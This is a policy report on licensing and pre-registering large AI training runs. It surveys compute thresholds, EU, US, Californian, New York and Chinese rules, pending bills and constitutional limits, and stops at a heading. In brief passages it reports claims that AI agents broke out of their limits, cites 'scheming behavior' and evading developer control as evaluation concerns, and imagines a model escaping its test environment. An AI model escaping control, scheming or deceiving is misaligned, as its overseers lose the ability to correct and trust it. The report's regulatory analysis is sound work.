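# Tiered licensing and pre-registration of large AI training runs

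## What does it mean to license or register a training run?

Registration and licensing of training runs are two ways for a government to regulate an AI model before the model exists. A training run is a computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Under a pre-registration rule, the developer must file a description of the run with a public authority before starting it. Under a licensing rule, the developer must get the authority's permission for the run, and the authority can attach conditions to that permission or withdraw it. Advocates of such rules are mostly concerned with frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time.

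*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, notes that governments already require permission for air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. AI doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because some of the danger may arise at a stage that most industries would regard as research.

### From random numbers to a released model

A new model's parameters start as random values, and the model can do nothing useful, as Smith explains in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024). In pre-training, the first large run, the model receives enormous quantities of text and other data, usually with the task of predicting the next fragment of a word. The training software adjusts the parameters to improve these predictions, which produces a model with broad but rough abilities.

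Post-training is any training that comes after pre-training. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Deployment means offering the model to other people, through a website or a programming interface, or by publishing its parameters (also known as weights) for anyone to download.

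The amount of training done after pre-training matters for any rule about runs. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much computation as pre-training, and they advised regulators to count pre-training alone. Their estimate predates the long reinforcement-learning runs behind newer reasoning models. They also acknowledged that improvements made after pre-training could add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. A rule that covered only pre-training could therefore miss much of what makes a model powerful.

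### When a rule can apply

Before the run starts, an authority can examine only plans, because there is no model to test yet. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that those plans could cover where the computing cluster is, who owns it, how it is secured, which teams will test the model and how many weeks they will have. Anderljung and colleagues stress that particular abilities can improve quite suddenly as models grow, so the developer's own forecast may be wrong. But the authority can still prevent the model from being created, and the developer has not yet spent the money for the run.

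During the run, the developer can test unfinished versions of the model. Smith would make regular testing a condition of the licence. The authority would then learn about the actual model and could order a halt if the results differed badly from the forecast.

A third opportunity comes when training ends and the developer's own staff begin to use the model. A thief can now copy the weights, but lawyers and journalists tend to overlook this stage because the public doesn't see it. Anderljung and colleagues add that a developer may never intend to release a model widely, and may instead use it to create intellectual property that it sells by other means. Rules that begin at release do not cover this internal use.

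Most people would expect developers to need a licence at release, as with a new medicine. The authority can then examine the finished product, but it may be too late, since nobody can recall a published model. In 2023, Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms.

A regulator can require licences at more than one of these moments. In Smith's sketch of how this might have worked for Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would apply for one licence to train the model there and another to deploy it. He also describes a less burdensome variant in which only deployment needs a licence, but the applicant must show that it trained the model safely and securely. This gives developers a reason to behave well during training, but it doesn't let the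 authority stop a bad run while it is going on.

### Measuring the size of a run

Any rule of this kind must distinguish large runs from small ones, and most proposals do so by the amount of computation. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Industry convention counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, according to a draft reporting rule from the US Commerce Department in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. FLOP measures the total over a whole run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or data centre.

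Take the H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, with a peak rate of 990 trillion operations a second. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they average 40% of the peak. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the time needed to perform 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) is

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 0.4 × 990 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days.

In the same 29 days, ten of these chips would perform 10^22 FLOP, a thousand would perform 10^24, and a million would perform 10^27. Proposals have set compute thresholds, the amounts of training computation above which a legal duty applies, throughout this range. The threshold determines whether a law covers a handful of companies or a great many university laboratories.

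A developer can estimate how much computation a training run will use before it begins, and a cloud provider can confirm the amount without seeing the developer's secrets. Heim and Koessler favour computation as a measure for these reasons, but only as a first filter, because they consider it a crude proxy for risk.

### Where the idea came from

The 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues listed 24 authors, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily agree with every claim. The paper argued that regulation should start during development because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. It argued that rules for particular uses of AI, such as policing or medicine, would leave much of this unaddressed.

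"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) proposed processes for writing safety standards, registration and reporting requirements so that governments could see what developers were doing, and ways to make developers comply. Compliance might begin with voluntary certification, which the paper described as probably insufficient, and go on to a supervisory authority that could impose fines. The paper argued that licensing, the most demanding option, was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. It warned that requiring licenses for the AI systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

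Their argument for licensing development as well as deployment drew on two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, undergo security assessments and admit inspectors. In both cases the law applies to research because the research is hazardous. A development licence for AI might similarly require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new run. They also warned that rules written too early may lock in the wrong requirements, that an authority without enough expertise may fall under the influence of the companies it oversees, and that the burden may slow work on safety.

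The idea was already circulating among a small group of researchers. Three of the white paper's authors also signed Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues' *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, which urged the British government to require AI companies to report training runs or, possibly in the future, to apply for a licence. Since then, others have turned the suggestion into detailed plans and draft laws, which differ greatly in how much they would require.

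The most restrictive proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs worldwide. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, combines a cap on computation with duties that grow as systems become more autonomous, general and intelligent; its *Appendixes* contain the details. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would require one licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP, another for data centres faster than 10^17 FLOP per second (about a hundred H100s at their peak rate), and a third for applications built on a licensed model.

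The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation in Washington, wrote two model bills for Congress. The 2024 bill would require permits for hardware, training, possession of weights and deployment once a system counted as "high-concern". The second bill (Center for AI Policy, 2025) is milder. It would make deployment permits depend on an independent audit and would exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion on training.

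Two bills introduced in Congress would not require a licence to train a model. Senate bill S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would let a new office in the Commerce Department review models before deployment and forbid the release of those with insufficient safeguards. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill that LegiScan (2026) lists as awaiting committee action, would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers, but would not license the developers themselves.

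### The ladder of controls

Set side by side, these schemes draw on six kinds of control, which form a rough ladder from weakest to strongest.

| Control | What the developer must do | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Report that a run is planned or under way | Ask questions and keep watch |
| Registration | File a set description before the run | Reject an incomplete filing, compare it with other records, and penalise an unregistered run |
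| Registration with a waiting period | File, then hold off for a fixed time | Study the plan and object before the time expires |
| Licence for the developer | Qualify as an organisation and keep to standing conditions | Refuse, inspect, add conditions, or suspend all the developer's covered runs |
| Licence for each run | Apply again for every covered run | Refuse or restrict a single run, for instance by capping its computation |
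| Prohibition | Refrain from the run | Stop it and punish those responsible |

Notification can require little of companies. Under the Commerce Department's draft rule, covered companies would have emailed the department each quarter about activities planned for the following six months, and then answered its questions. Registration is more demanding because the filing becomes part of an official record, and failing to file is an offence that an inspector can easily prove. Aguirre proposes a registration database for American runs above 10^25 FLOP.

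A registration rule can also carry conditions that make it work somewhat like a licence. TheZvi's *RTFB*, a close reading of the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, describes such a rule for "medium-concern" systems. The developer would register a training plan, test the system every month, and stop training and report if it scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks. No official would have to approve the start of the run, but the developer would have agreed in advance to stop if the system reached that score.

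Waiting periods and licences differ in who suffers when the authority is slow. Under a waiting period, the developer may go ahead if the authority doesn't respond in time. S. 5616 gives its review office a 90-day period of this kind, although the review concerns release rather than the start of training. Under a licence, the developer can't start training until the authority approves. An office with too few engineers would therefore be a weak safeguard under a waiting period and an obstacle to the whole industry under a licence.

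Choosing whether to license the developer or each training run is difficult. Anderljung and colleagues mention both options in a footnote without choosing between them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating the company, with duties that might begin at a certain level of annual spending on AI research or computation. Its argument is about regulation in general, but it also applies to licences. A company's security and internal safety procedures persist from one run to the next, so it makes sense to examine them once and then check that they are still being followed. Licensing each run is better when a trustworthy company plans something unusually dangerous, because the authority can review that specific plan.

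Under the 2024 model bill, a training permit would cover one system, and a developer that wanted to add features outside the original permit would have to file the paperwork again. TheZvi accepts the reason for this but doubts that officials would approve trivial changes easily while scrutinizing serious ones. The doubt seems fair, given how often developers retrain their models. A workable system would probably license the company for routine training and require individual approval only for runs that go well beyond its previous work.

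A prohibition can be temporary or partial. Scher and colleagues would leave runs below 10^22 FLOP free, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and ban anything larger, though these limits could change later. Aguirre would cap runs at 10^27 FLOP until governments agree to lift the cap. ControlAI would add bans based on what a system can do, including one on AI systems that improve other AI systems, regardless of how much computation the developer used. Such bans are much harder to apply before a run because officials can check the planned number of operations in an application but can only guess at the resulting system's abilities.

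## Does any government require permission to train a model, and could one lawfully do so?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United States or China requires a developer to get permission before training a general-purpose model. The EU asks only for notification. Chinese officials can keep a model from the public, but they examine it when a company wants to launch a service, after most of the training is over. Training licences exist only in bills and proposals. Congress could probably create one lawfully if it drafted the statute carefully, although no court has ruled on the question and some recent bills contain features that would be hard to defend.

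### The laws in force

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a rule about training runs. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer can argue in the notification that the model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can reject that argument, but the Act does not require the developer to wait for an answer before continuing.

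Developers of these models must also test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, running its own evaluations of a model, and ordering a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

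However, these are all market regulations, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A recital also excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as they aren't essential to a service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission can therefore learn about a training run early but still have no clear power to stop it.

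California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation. No developer has to notify the state before starting a training run.

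New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and its main duties begin on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The bill the legislature first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was the provision closest to a release control, but Hochul and the legislature agreed to amendments that removed it.

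China has the strictest control of any of these governments, but it applies before public launch rather than before training. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this amounts to a licence for the service, because the Cyberspace Administration of China and its local branches test how a model responds, including to politically sensitive questions, before they let the company launch. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train a model of any size and keep it in-house.

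### What Washington required, briefly

For fifteen months, the United States required companies to report large training runs to the government. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, applied to companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The companies also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found.

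Biden's order required only notification, the least restrictive type of control. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government collect information from industry. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and the Commerce Department never completed its draft rule for quarterly reports.

### Bills that would act at release

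S. 5616, which five senators introduced in the U.S. Congress in December 2024, would have gone much further than Biden's order, but at the release stage. It covered models above 10^26 operations that were general-purpose or designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear science or cyber operations. Developers would have had to run an evaluation designed by the bill's review office and submit the results before release. The office could then have forbidden the release if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model would have faced up to ten years in prison. The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

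A few of the bill's duties would have applied during development. Developers would have had to follow government standards for security and for testing during training. Owners of data centres faster than 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100s at peak rate) would have had to report the centres' locations. But the definitions weaken this part of the bill. A covered model had to be "accessible to users in the United States", so a developer could have argued that an unfinished model was not covered. "Deploy" meant giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so internal use did not count as deployment.

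The bill also didn't expressly forbid a developer from releasing a model during the 90-day review. It required the developer to notify the office before release, and it made releasing a forbidden model a crime. The Secretary of Commerce could have issued regulations on timing, and would have needed to, because otherwise a company could have published the weights the day after sending its notice.

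Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers that released a covered model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The threshold for coverage is again 10^26 operations. The evaluators would look for what the bill calls adverse incidents, which include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", according to the bill summary on Congress Docket. The bill sets no score that a model must reach, so it does not amount to a release licence.

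The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), before the U.S. Congress since July 2026, relies mostly on disclosure and outside scrutiny. Large developers, which the bill defines by revenue and spending, would publish a risk framework and pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. The framework would have to explain how the developer decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally, which S. 5616 did not cover. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident, for example by helping someone build a weapon or by evading its developer's control.

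The bill counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, and it covers a company as soon as the company starts a large enough run. But a newcomer would have at least 90 days after qualifying as a large developer to publish its framework. Since a run of that size can take about a month, the newcomer could finish training its first covered model before it had to publish any documents.

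A Senate draft reported in September 2026 would also let the federal government block models. That would make it more similar to S. 5616 than to the FRONTIER Act.

### A pause, then a charter

Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) would require permission to build a model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI and create a cabinet department to regulate AI after the pause.

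The permit scheme would come after the pause. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), which draws on the bill and its official summary, the pause would begin immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

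A charter of this kind licenses the developer. The bill may also require something like a licence for each project, since Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes rules requiring companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. Reports of the bill are clear that officials would have to approve the release, but less clear on whether they would also have to approve the plan before training could start. If officials only received the plan, a chartered company could begin a dangerous run without further permission.

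The bill took this shape late. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, promised a pause until the regulator had "clear rules and model review processes", but did not mention a charter. The version they introduced three weeks later is closer to tiered licensing than its title suggests, with a prohibited class, a licensed class, and a large unregulated class below 10^25 operations.

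Its weak point as a licensing law is the link between the two stages. The pause has no fixed end date, so if the Senate refused to confirm the department's leaders, or Congress refused to fund the department, the pause could become an indefinite ban that Congress never voted for. A statute could avoid this by letting another agency issue provisional charters after a set time.

The sponsors justify the pause partly by the companies' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as saying they would stop or pause development if their models advanced beyond their safeguards. The sponsors argue that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep this promise, even after AI agents at several companies broke out of their intended limits. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie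 Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that some staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

That Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse. The next Congress may be friendlier. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that support for the bill is growing as Democrats prepare to take over, though it isn't clear that moderates will join. Trump, who could veto any such bill, told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

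| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Strongest control | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Notification of large models; power to restrict or withdraw them | Notification can come during training; other powers depend on the market |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published framework and incident reports | Release and internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; main duties begin January 2027 | Published framework and incident reports | Mostly release and after |
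| China's interim measures | In force | In practice, a licence for the service | Before public release |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Notification | Before and during training |
| S. 5616 | Lapsed January 2025 | Review and possible prohibition | Before release |
| S. 2938 | Pending | Compulsory evaluation | Before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending | Published framework and independent checks | After a company qualifies, including internal use |
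| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pending | Prohibition, then a licence for the developer | Before training |

### Is training a model a form of speech?

Congress can regulate AI development under its power over interstate commerce, and it already requires permission for hazardous research in other fields. Before testing a new drug on people, a company must submit its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days, during which the agency can put the trial on hold. Licensing is harder to justify for AI because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and a licence to train a model begins to resemble a licence to publish if training is speech or an essential step towards it.

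American courts have treated computer code as speech in some settings. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician challenged a rule that required him to get an export licence before publishing encryption software. A federal appeals court panel held that the source code was expressive and that the licensing rule was unconstitutional, but the full court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It applied a more lenient test because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

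Model weights fit the second case better than the first. Programmers read source code to learn from each other, but almost nobody reads billions of numerical parameters for the ideas in them. Training is even further from expression, because the software is still adjusting those numbers and has no audience for them.

A developer would reply that the Constitution also protects the means of producing speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Paper and ink are not themselves speech, but the tax singled out the press and gave the state a way to punish it. A limit on computation could similarly single out companies whose product is text and give the government a way to punish them.

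The strength of this reply depends on whether the model's eventual output is protected speech, and scholars disagree. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it generally is, because companies shape how their models answer and because users have a right to receive information and to use tools in composing their own speech. Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that it is not, because nobody is communicating when a model answers, since its developers neither choose nor foresee the particular words. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

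Volokh and his co-authors seem to have the better argument about a finished chatbot. A law that forbade models to criticise the president would plainly threaten users' free speech rights, whoever counted as the speaker. But their argument does much less to protect a training run. A licence based on security, testing and the risk of mass casualties would leave users free to read and write what they liked, and would only delay or prevent the release of one more tool.

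A court could uphold a training licence requirement without deciding whether the First Amendment applies to it. The Supreme Court took this approach in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it assumed that the First Amendment applied and still upheld the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Court found that the government had an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and that the law burdened no more speech than it needed to.

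### When prior approval becomes prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order or rule that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional, most strongly when an official judges the content. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the board to decide within a short, fixed time. If the board wanted to ban a film, it had to go to court itself and prove that the film was unprotected, and the court had to rule promptly.

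If that test applied, S. 5616 would fail it. A developer that lost its first review, asked for another and then appealed to the Secretary of Commerce could spend 280 days in the department's review process. The department would never have to go to court to justify a prohibition, so the developer would have to sue. The bill did require an explanation and technical feedback, which would help a developer fix the model but would not replace judicial review.

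Courts apply a looser test to permits that don't depend on the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit rule for large gatherings in public parks without requiring all of the *Freedman* safeguards. The rule covered both football matches and political rallies, set definite grounds for refusal, and let applicants challenge a refusal in court. There would be a good argument for applying the looser test to an AI licence that depended on the amount of computation, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests.

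It is hard to keep content out of licensing decisions entirely, though. An official who asks whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent is asking about information. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, accepting that the risk of nuclear war could outweigh the presumption against prior restraint. The government abandoned the case only after other publications had printed similar material. A licensing statute would be legally safer if it covered only dangers this severe, as S. 5616 did by limiting its tests to weapons and cyber risks. A regulator that could also refuse a licence because a model spread misinformation or gave offensive answers would face a much more serious legal challenge.

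A license requirement for publishing weights would be the hardest for the government to defend, because publishing weights is closer to the conduct in *Bernstein* than anything else a developer does. If a statute licensed training and publication under one set of rules, a court that objected to the publication license could strike down both. Congress could reduce this risk by putting the two requirements in separate provisions and stating that each remains in force if the other is struck down.

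### Why an agency would need a new statute

A president might hope to use the Defense Production Act to create a licence without Congress. Biden's reporting rule relied on the Act, which also lets the government direct scarce materials to national defence. Those materials might conceivably include AI chips.

Under the major questions doctrine, a court would probably reject a general licence for the AI industry based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about military supplies. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. It ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not rely on a seldom-used provision of an old statute to move the country away from coal power. An AI licence would invite the same objection, because deciding which models may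 exist is a much broader use of the 1950 law than asking companies for information. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), agencies also can't count on judges to defer to their reading of an ambiguous statute.

A new statute would solve this problem only if Congress itself explicitly authorised refusals and stated which risks justify them, with a standard that courts could apply. The bills differ in how much they leave to officials. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could change the definition of an advanced system only if Congress approved. S. 5616 only let the Commerce Secretary recommend changes every two years. By contrast, Wilkins describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as giving the head of the new department total authority to define "advanced" AI and adjust the threshold over time.

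That authority would let the law adapt faster, and it might well survive a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court still allows Congress to delegate broad powers as long as it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide their use, and the Court rejected a challenge of this kind in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). But a threshold that one official can change without giving a reason is easy to challenge in court. Congress could keep most of the flexibility by requiring the official to base each change on evidence about what models of a given size can do.

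### What due process would demand

The Constitution also forbids the government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. A company applying for its first licence has a fairly weak claim because it has nothing to lose yet. Its claim is much stronger once it holds a licence and has spent billions of dollars relying on it. Courts then weigh the company's interest, the chance that officials will make a mistake, and the public's interest in acting quickly.

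These rules leave room for an emergency halt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer after officials found a drug in one of his horses. The Supreme Court allowed the state to suspend him before a full hearing to protect the integrity of the sport, but required a prompt hearing afterwards. The same approach would let a regulator stop a run within hours if the model had escaped its test environment, as long as the developer could contest the order within days.

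The federal Administrative Procedure Act already generally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it suspends or revokes the licence, except in cases of wilful violations or threats to public health or safety. The Act also keeps an existing licence in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application, so a regulator could not close down a licensed company by failing to answer.

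S. 5616 directed a Commerce Department official to impose penalties of up to $1 million a day. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company accused of securities fraud was entitled to a jury when the government sought civil penalties. It is uncertain whether that reasoning extends to breaches of a modern licensing rule, so the safest course would be for the government to seek large fines in court.

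A law with criminal penalties must make clear what it forbids. A compute threshold is clear, but the superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar is much less so. It would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

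Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI systems already in use have the forbidden traits. The objection has force because, according to Roll Call, the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or to modify their own functions, and the sponsors cite recent incidents as proof that current models are escaping control. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch, a difference that matters a great deal to an engineer who might be prosecuted. Congress could remove most of the doubt about what is banned by having the department designate a system as prohibited, after notice and a hearing, and by punishing only people who continued to develop it after that.

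The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. The owner would surely demand compensation, since the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The government could cite *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), in which the Supreme Court let Kansas shut down a brewery without paying its owner because a state may forbid uses of property that endanger the public. That defence would be stronger if the developer had trained the model illegally than if the run had been legal when it began.

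## What would a developer have to register before a run begins?

A useful filing would cover the dates of the run, the planned computation, the data, the location and security of the cluster, the abilities the developer expects the model to have, the tests it has arranged, and the results that would make it stop the run. Developers know most of this already, because a large run costs too much to start without a plan. The harder questions are how much they should disclose and who should see it.

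### The contents of a filing

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge gives the fullest list in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* The paper builds on a promise sixteen companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess risks before and during training.

If a developer registers a run's start and end dates, government testers can keep staff free for the weeks when the model will be ready, and security agencies can watch for spies during the run. Competitors can also use the dates to estimate when a new product will appear.

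The planned amount of computation shows whether the run will cross a legal threshold. A competitor could use the same figure to estimate the developer's costs and the model's likely performance. The European Commission notes, in guidelines quoted by PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, that developers can forecast the figure fairly well because they have to reserve the chips in advance. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) would accept a figure within 10% of an independent assessment.

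Developers guard their data more closely. A regulator would want to know whether the data include biological sequences, which could give the model abilities relevant to weapons, and whether the developer has checked for examples that an attacker planted to corrupt the model. But a list of sources could reveal a private collection or a licensing deal, and could give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit. McKernon and colleagues avoid this problem by having developers choose the types of data from a list and state the amount to within 5%, without saying where the data came from.

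Copyright rules already go further than that. The EU's template for public summaries of training data has separate entries for public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works* (2026) describes an American bill that would require developers to list copyrighted works in a public database 30 days before commercial release. A safety regulator has little use for authors' names, so it could leave copyright to these other rules and ask only about hazardous material. Developers would then have one less reason to resist.

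Researchers disagree about whether developers should have to register the cluster's location. With the location and owner, a regulator knows which building to inspect and which company to hold responsible. McKernon and colleagues would leave the location out because it would help spies and saboteurs, and governments don't always keep secrets. They cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records. They would ask instead for the cluster's total speed and the name of any cloud provider. They also recommend, less strongly, that developers report the number and type of chips and any major change to the hardware. Belfield would have developers give the location at least to the government, and points out that satellites can already see the gas turbines and power connections of a very large cluster. Belfield has the better case if the purpose is to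 control runs, since a regulator can't inspect or stop a run without knowing where it is.

Disclosures about security also need care, because the details would show an attacker where to look for weaknesses. The developer could tell the public that its protections meet its own commitments, and tell the government which of the five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute, it has reached.

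The forecast of the model's abilities is the most valuable item and the least reliable. The developer would state whether it expects the model to reach any of the danger levels in its own safety policy, which gives the government time to prepare. The forecast would also show competitors how good the next product is likely to be. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do, and they propose limits on computation for that reason. It would therefore be sensible to ask for a range of scores on named tests, so that the developer can express uncertainty but the forecast can still be checked against the results.

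The testing plan lists the internal teams and outside organisations that will examine the model and gives the number of weeks they will have. Belfield expects little objection to this, since companies usually publish such information after training. A regulator that has it earlier can complain that five days is too short while there is still time to change the schedule.

Finally, the developer would explain how it will monitor the model during training and what would make it stop the run. Belfield's list covers the monitoring. The developer should also name the test and score that would trigger a stop, and the person who must act on the result. Publishing these details could expose gaps in the monitoring, but without them a promise to stop "if necessary" is almost impossible to enforce.

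### Four designs compared

The idea of a registry for large models is older than Belfield's list. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed one in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. They wanted it to cover models near or slightly above GPT-4's level.

| Design | When the developer files | What it hands over | How the duty is enforced |
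|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | No later than first deployment | Confidential descriptions of size, training methods, data and known capabilities | Removal from the registry, which makes it unlawful to use the model |
| McKernon and colleagues | Before public deployment, with updates twice a year | Measurements, descriptions and test results, but no data sources or cluster location | Fines based on turnover; customers must check that a model is on the registry |
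| Belfield | Before training | Eight items, some for the public and some for the government | Voluntary commitments |
| Scher and colleagues | Before training | All training code, all training data and an estimate of total FLOP | No run may start without inspectors' written approval |

The first two proposals are for registries of models, not training runs. Hadfield and colleagues ask for a model's "known capabilities", which a developer can't supply before the model exists. Under McKernon and colleagues' rule, a company that never released its model would not have to register it.

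Both designs also rely on customers to enforce the registry. This takes little effort, because a bank or hospital has good reason to avoid a model it can't lawfully use, but it doesn't work for a model without customers. The nearest equivalent for training runs would be to forbid cloud companies from starting a covered run without a registration number, though this would not affect developers that own their data centres.

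Article IV of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is far more intrusive because developers would have to show officials the actual code and data, either at the training site or through a secure system that logged the officials' access. Officials could refuse the run if the developer didn't show them enough, but inspectors could not take storage devices away. Developers would find it much harder to be vague about their data if officials could search the files.

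Even with full access to the training data, inspectors could not read it all. A dataset of 40 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, contains roughly 30 trillion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 200,000 years to read them. Inspectors would have to search the data with software, and they would find only what they had thought to search for.

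A short filing, together with the power to inspect code and data on site, seems better for a national regulator. The filing could become more demanding as models become more dangerous. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, imagines simple notification becoming a required risk assessment and eventually approval of individual runs, as already happens with rocket launches.

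### Who may read it

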